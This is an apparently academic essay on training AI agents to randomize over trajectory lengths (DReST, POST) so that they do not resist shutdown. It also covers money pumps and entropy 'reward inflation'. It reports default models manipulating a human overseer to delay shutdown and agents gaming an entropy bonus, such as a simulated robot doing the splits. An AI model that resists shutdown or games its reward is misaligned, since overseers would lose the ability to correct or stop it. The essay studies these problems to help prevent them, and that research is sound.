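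People also seem to be more consistent when they can decline to choose. *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) cites three earlier studies with this result, including *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022), on monetary gambles. We would expect this result if people who have to choose pick arbitrarily between options they cannot compare. But it could also occur because people decline the choices in which they are most likely to make mistakes.

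In their own experiment, Dohmen and Gerasimou gave 308 subjects in Britain and Germany the same 15 menus of lotteries in each of five rounds, without feedback. Subjects could defer any choice at a small expected cost. In the last round, 57.5% made choices that fit a single ranking without ties, nearly twice the share in the first round. This suggests that many of the early inconsistencies were errors, since neither a taste for randomizing nor a preference gap would by itself make choices more consistent with practice. However, people with gaps could also become more consistent by settling into a habit.

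Subjects can also be consistent within each round without keeping the same ranking in every round. Only about a quarter of the subjects made choices that fitted one complete ranking over all 75 decisions, and about half of those rankings needed at least one tie. Dohmen and Gerasimou conclude that indifference can explain some of the variation that looks irrational. They count changed answers as indifference only if the resulting ties fit a complete ranking. Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned in 1959 that without such a restriction, we could explain almost any inconsistency as indifference.

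Some of the apparent ties could still be gaps. The menus included only nine of the 21 possible pairs of lotteries, so they may have left out comparisons that would have revealed a gap. Subjects rarely deferred, and mostly did so on the harder menus. But deferring had a cost and picking a lottery at random did not, so a person with a preference gap had good reason to pick one anyway.

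## Do agents trained to randomize between trajectory lengths have preference gaps?

Researchers can train an artificial agent to behave in a chosen way, whereas experimenters studying people have to work with the preferences those people already have. The DReST reward function trains agents to behave as in the two-lengths example, choosing a trajectory length at random and always taking the best trajectory of that length. Agents learn to do this quite well. It is harder to say whether they then have preference gaps, partly because of how the researchers define preference and partly because the reward function divides each result by the best one available for that length.

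### Why define preference as certain choice?

Thornley and colleagues, who use the certainty reading, acknowledge that preferring x can also mean, for example, feeling happier about x, representing it as more rewarding or judging it better. An agent could represent a long trajectory as more rewarding than a short one and still choose between them at random. It would then lack a preference only in their behavioural sense.

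They define preference by choice because they are interested in behaviour, because the definition fits ordinary judgments, and because decision theorists commonly define it this way. Their most important reason is that an agent without a preference in this sense will plausibly not give anything up to change the odds between trajectory lengths, and so will not resist shutdown.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) keep this definition in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They defend it against an alternative, on which an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would stick with the status quo. They object that some choices have no status quo, as when the holidaymaker has not yet booked anything. They also consider a person who chooses A over B 70% of the time. If she preferred A, they argue, she would be deliberately choosing a worse option 30% of the time, which seems irrational.

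This last argument is weak. If her choices are noisy, she does not choose the worse option deliberately. An agent with an entropy bonus does in a sense choose it deliberately, but only as part of the policy that it ranks highest.

### How DReST rewards random choice

The researchers have the agent play through the same environment many times. They call each run a mini-episode and a series of runs a meta-episode. In the experiments, the agent moves around a small grid and collects coins. It can also press a button that delays shutdown, which gives it a longer trajectory. In mini-episode i, collecting a coin worth c earns a reward of

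λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier mini-episodes in the series in which the agent chose its current trajectory length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most that the agent could collect with that length. The experiments also discount coins that the agent collects later in a run, but we can ignore that discounting here.

If the agent had spread its earlier choices evenly, it would have chosen each length (i − 1)/k times. The exponent is positive for a length the agent has chosen more often than that, which lowers the reward, and negative for a length it has chosen less often, which raises the reward.

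In the main gridworld, the best coin on a short trajectory is worth 2 and the best on a long one is worth 3. Dividing by m turns both into 1. With λ = 0.9, a series might begin like this:

| Mini-episode | Earlier choices | Reward for the best long trajectory | Reward for the best short trajectory | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | Long |
| 2 | One long | 0.949 | 1.054 | Long |
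| 3 | Two long | 0.900 | 1.111 | Short |
| 4 | Two long, one short | 0.949 | 1.054 | Short |
| 5 | Two long, two short | 1 | 1 | |

The agent earns about 4.11 in the first four mini-episodes. It would have earned 3.70 by choosing the long trajectory every time. If it had collected the coin worth 1 instead of the coin worth 2 on a short trajectory, it would have received half the reward for that mini-episode.

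The agent cannot observe which mini-episode it is in or what it chose before, so it has to use the same probabilities every time. Suppose there are only two mini-episodes and the agent chooses the long trajectory with probability p. The first mini-episode pays 1. The second pays 0.949 if the agent chooses the same length again and 1.054 if it switches, so its expected total reward is about

2.054 − 0.105(p² + (1 − p)²).

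This is highest at p = ½, where it equals 2.001. Always choosing the same length earns 1.949. An agent that could remember its first choice would switch lengths and earn 2.054 for certain. The agent therefore randomizes for the same reason as the robot without memory in one of two identical-looking rooms. Neither can tell its situations apart, so choosing randomly earns more than always making the same choice.

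In this case, DReST also works like a bonus for spreading choices over lengths, with a quadratic term in place of entropy. Every policy has a numerical expected reward, so this objective, like the entropy-regularized one, gives a complete ranking of policies, without preference gaps. A gap could exist only between trajectories.

### Two metrics and a theorem

Thornley and colleagues measure how well an agent has learned the pattern with two metrics, which they write in capitals to separate them from the everyday notions:

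USEFULNESS = Σ P(l) · E[C | l] / max E[C | l],

NEUTRALITY = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l).

The sums are over trajectory lengths l. P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l, C is the value of the coins it collects, and the maximum is over all policies. USEFULNESS is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. NEUTRALITY is the entropy of its choice of length, measured in bits. With two lengths, it ranges from 0 when the agent always chooses the same length to 1 when it chooses each with equal probability.

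Suppose an agent takes the long trajectory 70% of the time and always collects the coin worth 3 there. On the short trajectory, it collects the coin worth 2 half the time and a coin worth 1 the other half. Its USEFULNESS is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.925, and its NEUTRALITY is 0.881.

USEFULNESS leaves out how many coins are available at each trajectory length. Thornley and colleagues deliberately left this out because an agent that maximized its expected number of coins would always choose the length with more coins, and more advanced agents of this kind might resist shutdown.

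They also state a theorem that, in any meta-episode with more than one mini-episode, every policy that maximizes expected DReST reward has the highest possible USEFULNESS and NEUTRALITY. The claim about USEFULNESS holds because the discount is always positive, so collecting more coins on the chosen trajectory always increases the reward.

The claim about NEUTRALITY is true for two mini-episodes but false in general. With two lengths, the expected reward in mini-episode i for an agent that collects the best coins is

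λ^(−(i − 1)/2) [p(1 − (1 − λ)p)^(i − 1) + (1 − p)(1 − (1 − λ)(1 − p))^(i − 1)],

because each earlier mini-episode multiplies the expected discount for the long trajectory by 1 − (1 − λ)p, and likewise for the short one. With λ = 0.9 and 64 mini-episodes, the settings of the main experiment, even odds earn a total of about 66.9, while a 30–70 split earns 67.6. The reward for a neglected length keeps growing, so in a long series the agent can gain by neglecting one length and choosing it occasionally. The proof relies on the claim that making the odds more even in one mini-episode never lowers the expected reward in later ones, which is not true. With 32 mini-episodes and the same λ, even odds are the best policy.

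The error may matter little in practice. If a learning algorithm credits each choice only with the reward from its own mini-episode, it pushes the agent towards choosing each length with equal probability, however long the series is, because the length the agent chooses more often earns less reward.

### What the gridworld agents learned

Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten default agents, whose reward was the value of each coin they collected. Each agent played 131,072 mini-episodes in the main gridworld. The agents used a table with a separate entry for each situation they could observe, rather than a neural network. The average results were as follows.

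| Agents | NEUTRALITY | USEFULNESS |
|---|---|---|
| DReST | 0.9945 | 0.900 |
| Default | 0.199 | 0.936 |

A NEUTRALITY of 0.9945 corresponds to odds of about 54 to 46, and one of 0.199 to about 97 to 3. The default agents nearly always pressed the button and collected the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, then collected the best coin for the length they had chosen. They learned to do so about as quickly as the default agents.

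The researchers repeated the comparison in eight other gridworlds, with similar results. In one, the short trajectory offered a coin worth 3 and the long one only a coin worth 1. The default agents always chose the short trajectory, while the DReST agents still randomized. In another, both trajectories offered a coin of the same value, but the default agents always took the shorter one, so on the certainty reading they preferred it.

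The agent could instead learn the value of each action and choose by a softmax. But one temperature cannot make it reliably take the better coin and also keep its choice between lengths nearly even when its value estimates are slightly off. Suppose the best and second-best coins on a short trajectory are worth 1 and 0.5 after division by m. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent takes the worse coin 0.7% of the time, so on the certainty reading it has no preference between the two coins. Lowering the temperature to 0.02 makes this mistake extremely rare, though still possible. But if the agent then overestimates the value of the long trajectory by 0.05, it chooses that length 92% of the time.

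A softmax over learned values always gives bad actions some probability, so Thornley and colleagues trained the policy directly with REINFORCE, which makes choices more likely when they lead to higher rewards. The scores that such a policy converts into probabilities need not match the actions' values, so the probability of a bad action can keep shrinking. But it reaches zero only in the limit, and an observer cannot confirm that it is zero from a finite number of choices.

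### One agent in many environments

Thornley and colleagues trained a separate agent for each gridworld. Cullen and colleagues instead trained single agents to handle many, using neural networks and two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. They made 976 training gridworlds by rotating, reflecting and shifting 34 basic designs, then tested the agents on gridworlds with new designs.

| Agents, on new gridworlds | NEUTRALITY | USEFULNESS |
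|---|---|---|
| PPO with DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C with DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |
| PPO with default reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| A2C with default reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |

The DReST agents were more USEFUL than the default agents on new gridworlds, although with PPO they were less USEFUL than the default agents on the training gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the DReST agents from overfitting to the training gridworlds. In shorter runs, training on more varied gridworlds raised the PPO agents' NEUTRALITY on new gridworlds from 0.524 with the 34 basic designs alone to 0.805 with all 976.

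The default PPO agents had an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.015, which rewards spreading probability over single moves, but they still showed no measurable randomness in their choice of length. An entropy bonus of this kind and size is evidently not enough to keep an agent randomizing between lengths.

The averages do not show how the DReST agents randomized in each gridworld. A NEUTRALITY of 0.747 could come from a 79–21 split in every gridworld, or from a 50–50 split in three quarters of the gridworlds and always choosing one particular length in each of the rest. In the second case, the agent would prefer one length to the other in a quarter of the gridworlds, violating POST.

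The results for language models are clearer. Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on descriptions of gridworlds in which pressing a button gave access to a more valuable coin. They varied the values of the two coins and used higher values in the test than in training. On 1,000 test prompts, a model trained with the default reward always pressed the button and took the better coin. A DReST model did so 436 times, took the other coin without pressing the button 564 times, and never chose any of the three worse options. Its average NEUTRALITY was 0.966.

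The model also gave a brief reason with each answer. It once wrote that pressing the button was optimal because the coin was worth more, and another time that leaving the button alone was optimal. An agent that drew a new ranking for each choice would give reasons like these. But the model wrote its reasons after its answers, so they may only be rationalizations.

The same researchers later fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on prompts from 40 kinds of task. Each prompt offered a better and a worse option of each length. They tested the models on 500 prompts from other kinds of task and read the probability of each answer directly from the model. Training lowered Qwen's average probability of choosing a long option from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both models almost never chose the worse option of either length.

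In another test, the models could influence when they would be shut down. Doing so raised their expected score by making a long run more likely, but lowered their score in runs of either length. In one prompt from the earlier study, for example, a model that did nothing had a 90% chance of a short run with 21 coins and a 10% chance of a long run with 46. If it influenced the human overseer, it had a 25% chance of a short run with 8 coins and a 75% chance of a long run with 30, which raised its expected number of coins from 23.5 to 24.5.

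In that earlier study, the default model influenced the overseer in 91% of 100 prompts and the DReST model in 47%. Since there were only two options, a model that had only learned to answer at random would influence the overseer about half the time. The later experiments are more convincing because both models' average probability of influencing shutdown ended up well below one half after training. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. However, Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have raised its score for both lengths, so it seems to have learned something broader than POST.

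On the majority reading, these results show that the trained models nearly always preferred not to influence the time of shutdown, since influencing it was the more likely answer in at most about 1% of prompts. But on the certainty reading, which the researchers use, average probabilities of 0.30 and 0.23 mean that the models often lacked a preference.

### Are the missing preferences gaps?

Thornley and colleagues argue that DReST agents have preference gaps by comparing two gridworlds. In the first, the agents always choose a long trajectory with a coin worth 2 over a long one with a coin worth 1, but choose at random between the long trajectory with the coin worth 2 and a short one with a coin worth 1. In the second, they choose at random between a long and a short trajectory that each offer a coin worth 1. If one agent made all these choices, its two random choices could not both reflect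 ties, for the same reason as in the two-lengths example.

But no single agent made all these choices, because each gridworld had its own agents. We could not show that the holidaymaker has a preference gap by asking her one question and other people the rest. Thornley and colleagues expected a single agent to show the same pattern, and the fine-tuned language models largely do. The Llama model in the first study never took the less valuable coin after pressing the button, and it randomized between the two lengths over a wide range of coin values.

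That study tested only small sweetenings, however. In the test prompts, the better coin was worth at most 55 and the other at least 30, so the long trajectory never offered twice as much as the short one. The counts also pool all the prompts, so they do not show whether the model pressed the button more often when the better coin was worth much more, although an average NEUTRALITY of 0.966 makes large shifts unlikely.

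The division by m is a more serious problem. Suppose the best short trajectory offers 2 and we raise the best long one from 3 to 300. The value of the coin c and the maximum m both rise by a factor of 100, so the reward for the long trajectory stays the same. A DReST agent therefore never gains reward by responding to this sweetening. We can infer from its even odds that the training worked, but not how the agent would compare the two trajectories if the reward had allowed a difference between them.

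Training does not make a gap any less real if a gap is only a pattern of choices. But the division also suggests a different explanation of the pattern, in which the agent has ties and no gaps. Suppose it values each trajectory by its share of the best available pay for that length. In the two-lengths example, trajectories s1 and l1 each pay one dollar, while s2 and l2 each pay two. The agent then assigns these values:

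| Menu | s1 | l1 | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 and l1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| s1 and l2 | 1 | – | 1 |
| l1 and l2 | – | 0.5 | 1 |
| s1, l1 and l2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the agent breaks ties by tossing a coin, it makes exactly the choices in the two-lengths example. It has a complete and transitive ranking on every menu, but the ranking changes with the menu. It is indifferent between s1 and l1 when they are the only options, but prefers s1 when l2 is available. The sweetening test indicates a gap because it compares choices from different menus and assumes one fixed preference explains them all.

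Thornley's Second Theorem also assumes that preferences do not vary with the menu. If we accept this assumption, the agent has preference gaps, but otherwise we can describe the agent as indifferent between the best trajectories of each length. We cannot tell from choices alone which description is right, because both fit the agent's choices from every menu. The description with gaps is simpler because it needs only one preference relation, while the one with indifference is closer to how the reward function calculates rewards.

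### What happens without the division?

Thornley and colleagues removed the division in an experiment with "lopsided rewards". One coin was worth 1 and the other was worth x. They trained ten new DReST agents for each value of x they tested, from 0.01 to 100. The agents' odds of choosing each length now depended on x. NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5 for every x from 0.1 to 10, which means that the agents chose the less likely length at least about 11% of the time. The experiment shows how a sweetening during training affects the policy that agents learn, but it doesn't show how an already trained agent responds to one, because each agent saw only one value of x.

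We can estimate the size of this response if the learning algorithm credits each choice only with the reward from its own mini-episode. The choice probabilities then settle where both lengths give the same average reward after discounting. With λ = 0.9 and 64 mini-episodes, the agent chooses the length with the higher undiscounted reward 60% of the time if that reward is twice the other, and 84% of the time if it is ten times the other. When the ratio exceeds about 28, the discount can no longer make up for the difference, and the agent always chooses that length.

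On the certainty reading, such an agent has no preference at ratios up to 28 but has one at higher ratios. By the sweetening test, it has a preference gap, but a finite one, like that of a person who is swayed by a thousand euros but not by breakfast. On the majority reading, even the smallest advantage gives the agent a preference.

Thornley and colleagues discuss this experiment because designers of advanced agents may not know the correct value of m. They argue that a rough estimate is enough, perhaps based on the agent's performance in earlier runs, and that a smaller λ would make the odds less sensitive to errors in that estimate. However, training was unstable in their own tests with a small λ and long meta-episodes. They add that the odds need not be even, because an agent that chooses between lengths with moderately biased odds should still refuse to give up anything to change them.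 This answers a worry about safety, but it does not show that the agent has a preference gap, since its odds respond to the value of each length.

Thorstad has the opposite complaint, that DReST agents respond too little. He imagines a gridworld in which an agent can collect more coins by extending its run. As the number of extra coins grows, a DReST agent keeps randomizing and loses more compared with an ordinary agent. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, the DReST agent collects 50.5 on average. Thorstad thinks agents should often prefer longer runs, because they can use the extra time to do good. The loss comes from the same insensitivity to sweetening that supports the case for a gap, so designers cannot eliminate the loss without weakening that case.

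### An entropy bonus on length alone

We can also train an agent to choose randomly between trajectory lengths without DReST, by giving it an entropy bonus only for its choice of length. The agent maximizes its expected reward plus the temperature times the entropy of its trajectory lengths. For any length it chooses, it always takes the trajectory with the highest expected reward, because randomizing among trajectories of the same length would lower its expected reward without increasing the entropy bonus. Its choice between lengths is then a softmax over the expected rewards of the best trajectory of each length.

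Suppose the best long trajectory is worth 3, the best short one is worth 2, and the temperature is 1. The agent goes long with probability

exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(2)) = 0.731.

If we raise the long trajectory's value to 5, the probability of choosing it rises to 0.953. The agent always takes the long trajectory worth 5 over the one worth 3 and chooses at random between either of them and the short one. On the certainty reading, it satisfies POST, and the sweetening test indicates a preference gap. Yet every improvement to the best long trajectory, however small, makes the agent choose it more often. Its objective ranks all policies, and each length has a value on a single scale.

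The next table compares this agent with DReST agents when the best short trajectory is worth 2. The row for DReST without division uses the same assumptions as the estimate above.

| Training objective | Probability of going long if the best long trajectory is worth 3 | If it is worth 5 | If it is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DReST | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| DReST without division by m | 56% | 64% | 100% |
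| Entropy bonus on length | 73% | 95% | Just under 100% |
| Entropy bonus on length, with division by m | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last row shows that the division, not the method of randomizing, makes an agent insensitive to sweetening. With the division, the best trajectory of each length is worth 1, so the entropy bonus also leads to even odds, however much reward each length offers. Cullen and colleagues mention a similar objective, a weighted sum of USEFULNESS and NEUTRALITY, as an alternative to DReST. They prefer DReST because the two metrics are impractical to calculate in large environments.

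The column for a long trajectory worth 100 shows a weakness in the certainty reading. The agent with the plain entropy bonus chooses the short trajectory less than once in 10⁴² choices, so nobody would ever see it happen, but under this reading the agent lacks a preference. The DReST agent without the division chooses the short trajectory with probability zero, so it prefers the long one. The certainty reading therefore classifies these two agents differently, even though no experiment we could run would tell them apart, and it groups the first agent with one that chooses each length half the time.

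A cutoff of 0.9 would treat these two agents alike. Under that cutoff, the agent with the plain entropy bonus has no preference when the long trajectory is worth 3 but prefers it when it is worth 5, so it violates POST.

An observer can't detect the difference from high NEUTRALITY in one environment either. If both lengths happen to give the same reward, the agent with the plain entropy bonus has a NEUTRALITY of 1, like a perfect DReST agent. The observer has to change the reward for one length and measure whether the same agent's odds of choosing that length change. Each extra unit of reward multiplies these odds by 2.72 for the agent with the entropy bonus at a temperature of 1, and leaves them unchanged for a perfect DReST agent.

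## Would a random chooser pay to change the odds, and can it be exploited?

An observer can also test whether an agent would give something up to change the odds between its options. This test distinguishes some agents that make identical choices in the two-lengths example. "Prefers" again means "always chooses", unless stated otherwise.

### Paying to bias a coin

Thornley and colleagues imagine a person who is free to pick either of two options but decides by flipping a coin, and who pays to bias the coin. If she cares which option she gets, she could have picked the one she wanted for free, and if she doesn't care, she has no reason to pay.

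Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, turns this thought into a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Suppose an agent has no preference between any two of the lotteries X₁, …, Xₙ. Suppose also that it weakly prefers each of them to a counterpart Y₁, …, Yₙ, and strictly prefers at least one. Then the agent must prefer

p₁X₁ + … + pₙXₙ to q₁Y₁ + … + qₙYₙ,

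where the first expression is a lottery that gives X₁ with probability p₁, and so on, and every probability is strictly between zero and one. The move from the p's to the q's is the shift, and the cost is that the agent gets the Y's instead of the X's.

Thornley's example is a shop that gives away ice cream and spins a wheel to pick the flavour. You have no preference between the flavours, and the person behind the counter offers to make one of them more likely if you pay a dollar. Thornley expects you to refuse, whether you are indifferent between the flavours or have preference gaps. The test can therefore distinguish indifference and gaps from other causes of random choice, but not from each other.

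Suppose an agent faces a 90% chance of s2 and a 10% chance of l2. It can pay one dollar to make the odds even, and paying turns s2 into s1 and l2 into l1. The four agents in the table all make the same choices between single trajectories, but they respond differently to this offer.

| Agent | Does it pay? |
|---|---|
| Has preference gaps and satisfies the costly-shift condition | Never |
| Values each trajectory by its share of the best pay for that length | Never |
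| Tosses a coin between two utility functions | Half the time |
| Ranks policies by the lower of the same two expected utilities | Always |

The last two agents use the same utilities as before. On heads, s1, s2, l1 and l2 have utilities of 11, 12, 1 and 2. On tails, they have utilities of 1, 2, 11 and 12. Paying lowers the expected utility from 11 to 6 on heads but raises it from 3 to 6 on tails, so the coin-tossing agent pays only on tails. The cautious agent always pays because its worst case improves from 3 to 6.

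An agent might also refuse for reasons unrelated to the odds. Thornley's First Theorem assumes that agents care only about what results, not about whether they have tampered with the shutdown button. Thorstad points out that some natural responses to the theorem reject this assumption. Similarly, a customer who disapproves of bribes would refuse to pay the dollar even if she had a favourite flavour.

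### From refusing to pay to allowing shutdown

The costly-shift condition connects random choice to shutdown. Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of a short run with one paperclip and a 10% chance of a long run with three. If it resists, it has a 10% chance of a short run with none and a 90% chance of a long run with two. Resisting raises the expected number of paperclips from 1.2 to 1.8, but the agent makes one fewer paperclip in a run of either length. A POST agent that satisfies the condition therefore always allows shutdown.

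This reasoning resembles an argument that is known to fail. In a case from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you find the windscreen intact or smashed, you would rather not have paid. But you should pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley replies that you prefer paying with an intact windscreen to not paying with a smashed one, whereas a POST agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one.

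The conclusion also requires that resistance use resources the agent could put toward its goals. Thornley and colleagues argue that it nearly always does, since it takes time, energy or computing power. If resistance took no resources, the condition would not rule it out, and an agent without a preference would sometimes resist.

### Why should an agent satisfy the condition?

One argument is that training would teach a random chooser not to pay to change the odds. Suppose an agent fetches coffee and picks at random between two identical cups. Its user has no reason to correct this. But if the agent bribes the barista to hand over the right-hand cup more often, it wastes the user's money, so training would discourage the bribe.

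Thornley and colleagues also prove that an agent that violates the condition could do better by its own standards. Suppose an agent is equally likely to face two situations. In the first, it chooses freely between s2 and l2 and takes each half the time. In the second, it faces the 90–10 lottery from the table and always pays a dollar to make the odds even. Overall, it gets a short trajectory and a long one equally often.

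The chooser could get the same overall odds without paying. If it refuses the offer and takes l2 in 90% of its free choices, it gets s2 half the time and l2 half the time. It never loses the dollar, so this policy dominates the first one.

The proof assumes that the agent cares about its overall odds and not about which situation produced them. A person whose tastes really change from day to day could object that she wants the long trajectory today, and that getting it more often on other days doesn't make up for missing it now.

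Having preference gaps also doesn't imply the condition, which requires the agent to prefer refusing to pay the dollar. The two utility functions in the table disagree about whether to pay, so an agent that requires both to agree has a gap between paying and refusing too.

Thornley's argument includes a further condition, that the agent has no preference between two lotteries unless they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths. Thornley and colleagues derive this condition from POST and three other assumptions, including Lederman's Negative Dominance. A POST agent that satisfies both conditions must violate independence.

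The conflict appears when the agent compares an even chance of s2 or l1 with a 25% chance of s1 and a 75% chance of l1. The costly-shift condition requires the agent to prefer the first lottery. Both lotteries contain a 50% chance of l1, and by independence, removing it doesn't change the preference. The agent should then prefer a certain s2 to an even chance of s1 or l1. But s2 is always short and the other lottery may be long, so the agent has no preference between them.

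Anyone who accepts independence therefore has a reason to reject one of these conditions, while anyone who agrees with Lederman would reject independence instead.

The condition also makes behaviour depend on very small probabilities. If a POST agent chooses between s2 for certain and l1 for certain, it gives up a dollar for the long trajectory about half the time. Suppose instead that each option has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the other length, and that the first option pays two dollars at either length while the second pays one. The agent must then always choose the first option.

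Thornley answers that competent agents never give any length a probability of zero. An agent that gave a length zero probability could never change its mind, whatever evidence it saw, and would accept absurd bets against that length. This is a good argument about beliefs, but it means that agents trained on choices between options with known lengths have to behave quite differently once each option leaves every length possible.

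Thornley and colleagues call their argument "somewhat speculative" and plan to test whether agents built on language models satisfy the condition. The two larger models that Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned usually refused to pay to influence the time of shutdown, but the condition requires an agent to always refuse.

### Paying for a longer run

An entropy-regularized agent may pay for a longer run even if it has nothing to do there. Suppose all rewards are zero, there is no discounting, and the agent can stop now or continue for four steps with four actions each. By the soft Bellman equation, each of the four steps adds τ log 4 to the value of continuing, so continuing is worth

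4τ log 4 = τ log 256.

Stopping is worth zero, so the odds of continuing are exp(log 256), or 256 to 1. Because the temperature cancels, lowering it doesn't make the agent more likely to stop. There are 256 ways to continue and one way to stop, and the agent takes each of the 257 equally often.

The temperature does affect how much the agent would pay. At a temperature of 0.1, continuing is worth 0.555, so the agent continues more often than not at any price up to about 0.55. At a price of 0.3, it still continues 93% of the time, so on the majority reading it prefers paying 0.3 for a longer run with no reward to stopping. If the designers replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from uniform choice, the four steps are worth nothing, and the agent stops half the time and pays nothing to continue.

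In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) found this incentive in trained agents and called it "reward inflation". They demonstrate it with a chain of five positions. The agent starts at one end and loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the other end, where the episode stops. With an entropy weight of 0.2, moving at random earns a bonus of about 0.14 per step, so the agent gains about 0.09 for every step it stays away from the end. Agents trained with this fixed weight made almost no progress. When the algorithm could adjust the weight, agents eventually learned to finish, but more slowly than agents whose values excluded the bonus.

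In a second task, a simulated two-legged robot had to walk to a distant point. One robot instead did the splits and stayed on the ground, which let it collect the bonus until time ran out. It took a long time to unlearn this, even after the bonus had become very small.

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. One subtracts a running average from the bonus so that the bonus averages zero. The other removes the bonus from the values and uses entropy only when updating the policy. Both helped on the ordinary walking task, but the second did better on a harder version with obstacles. With continuous actions, entropy can be negative, which instead gives the agent a reason to end the episode early.

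Whether a softmax agent satisfies the costly-shift condition depends on how we read its preferences. On the certainty reading, it has no preferences, so no shift is costly and it satisfies the condition trivially. On the majority reading, it lacks a preference only between options of exactly equal value, and it usually refuses to pay to change the odds of those options.

With a cutoff of 0.9, a random chooser can violate the condition. At this cutoff, the delivery robot with a temperature of 1 has no preference between a medium route worth 1.5 and a slow route worth 0. Suppose it has a 10% chance of the medium route and a 90% chance of the slow one, and can reverse these odds by accepting a penalty of 2.3 whenever it gets the slow route. The robot prefers the slow route without this penalty to the slow route with it, so the condition requires it to refuse. But accepting raises its expected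 value from 0.15 to 1.12, so it accepts 73% of the time.

### Small fees, many times

Random choice can also cost an agent money. Suppose an agent with a temperature of 1 holds one of two equally valuable goods, and a trader repeatedly offers to exchange it for the other for a fee of 0.1. The agent accepts each offer with probability

1 / (1 + exp(0.1)) = 0.475.

Over 100 offers, the agent pays about 4.75 in fees and ends up with a good worth as much as the one it started with. A higher fee of 1.28 earns the trader about 27.8 over 100 offers, although the agent accepts only 22% of them. This is the most that any fixed fee can earn at this temperature, and the maximum is proportional to the temperature.

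The loss depends on the agent making a fresh random choice each time. Suppose it instead draws a utility for each good once, with Gumbel noise, and keeps those utilities for all 100 offers. It still accepts the first offer with probability 0.475. If it accepts, it values the second good more, so it won't pay to get the first one back. If it refuses the first offer, it refuses all the others. It pays at most one fee, and 0.0475 on average. A trader can therefore distinguish the two agents by repeating the offer, even though they respond to a single offer with the same probabilities.

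The first agent hasn't lost anything under the entropy-regularized objective. Each offer costs it 0.0475 in expected fees but gives it 0.692 in entropy, a net gain of 0.644, so it would pay the trader to keep making offers. An agent that always refused would score zero.

If the agent's score is all that matters, it is not being exploited. That is hard to accept when its designers added the bonus only to help it learn, because they want it to earn money and by that standard it has wasted 4.75. An agent with random shocks to its rewards raises the same question. Its fees are wasted if the shocks are errors in its estimates, but not if they are real changes in what the goods are worth to it.

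### The money pump against preference gaps

A money pump is a series of exchanges that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that leaves it worse off overall. The usual pump against preference gaps needs only two exchanges. Suppose the holidaymaker has a gap between the mountains and the coast, whether or not the coast comes with breakfast. She holds a week at the coast with breakfast. The organisers offer to swap it for a week in the mountains and, if she accepts, offer to swap the mountains for the coast without breakfast.

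If she tosses a fair coin for each decision, she keeps the coast with breakfast half the time and ends up with the mountains or the plain coast a quarter of the time each. She would never have exchanged the coast with breakfast for the plain coast directly.

She can lose only a breakfast, but a POST agent choosing between certain trajectories can lose much more. It might trade a long trajectory in which it earns a million dollars for a short one, then trade that for a long one in which it earns one dollar. It makes both trades a quarter of the time, however large the loss.

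An agent with complete preferences and a softmax policy can be exploited by the same pump. Suppose A and B are equally valuable, a worse version of A is worth 0.1 less, and the temperature is 1. An entropy-regularized agent that plans for both choices ends up with the worse version 31% of the time, more often than the holidaymaker does. So vulnerability to a small loss doesn't show that an agent has a preference gap. If the worse version is worth 5 less, the softmax agent ends up with it only 0.3% of the time, while the POST agent still does so a quarter of the time, so increasing the possible loss helps an observer distinguish them.

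### Remembering what one turned down

The holidaymaker can avoid the loss by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the coast with breakfast for the mountains, she refuses the plain coast. She can still choose at random at the first step, and she ends up with either the coast with breakfast or the mountains.

Thornley defended a rule of this kind in his 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems*. Sami Petersen proved in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that agents with preference gaps can avoid strictly dominated strategies.

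The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the money pump in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He assumes that what an agent can rationally choose now depends only on the options still open to it, not on those it gave up earlier. Suppose two people have the same tastes and each holds a week in the mountains, but one of them turned down a week at the coast with breakfast yesterday. On Gustafsson's view, if both are offered the coast week without breakfast today, it can't be rational for only one of them to accept.

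A defender of the rule can reply that remembering past choices has no downside for the holidaymaker and protects her from a loss she herself recognizes. This seems a good enough reason to let the past matter. But an agent that forgets past offers can't follow the rule.

The rule also changes what her choices reveal. When the organisers first offer her the mountains or the plain coast, she takes each half the time. After she has turned down the coast with breakfast, she always takes the mountains over the plain coast. On the certainty reading, she now prefers them, so one of her preference gaps has become a preference.

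This rule would give a POST agent the preferences about length that POST is meant to prevent. Suppose the agent exchanges s2 for l1, and somebody then offers it s1. The rule requires it to refuse, since s1 is worse than s2. It now always chooses l1, a long trajectory, over s1, a short one, which POST forbids. An agent that chooses between certain trajectories must therefore either risk the loss or acquire preferences about length along the way.

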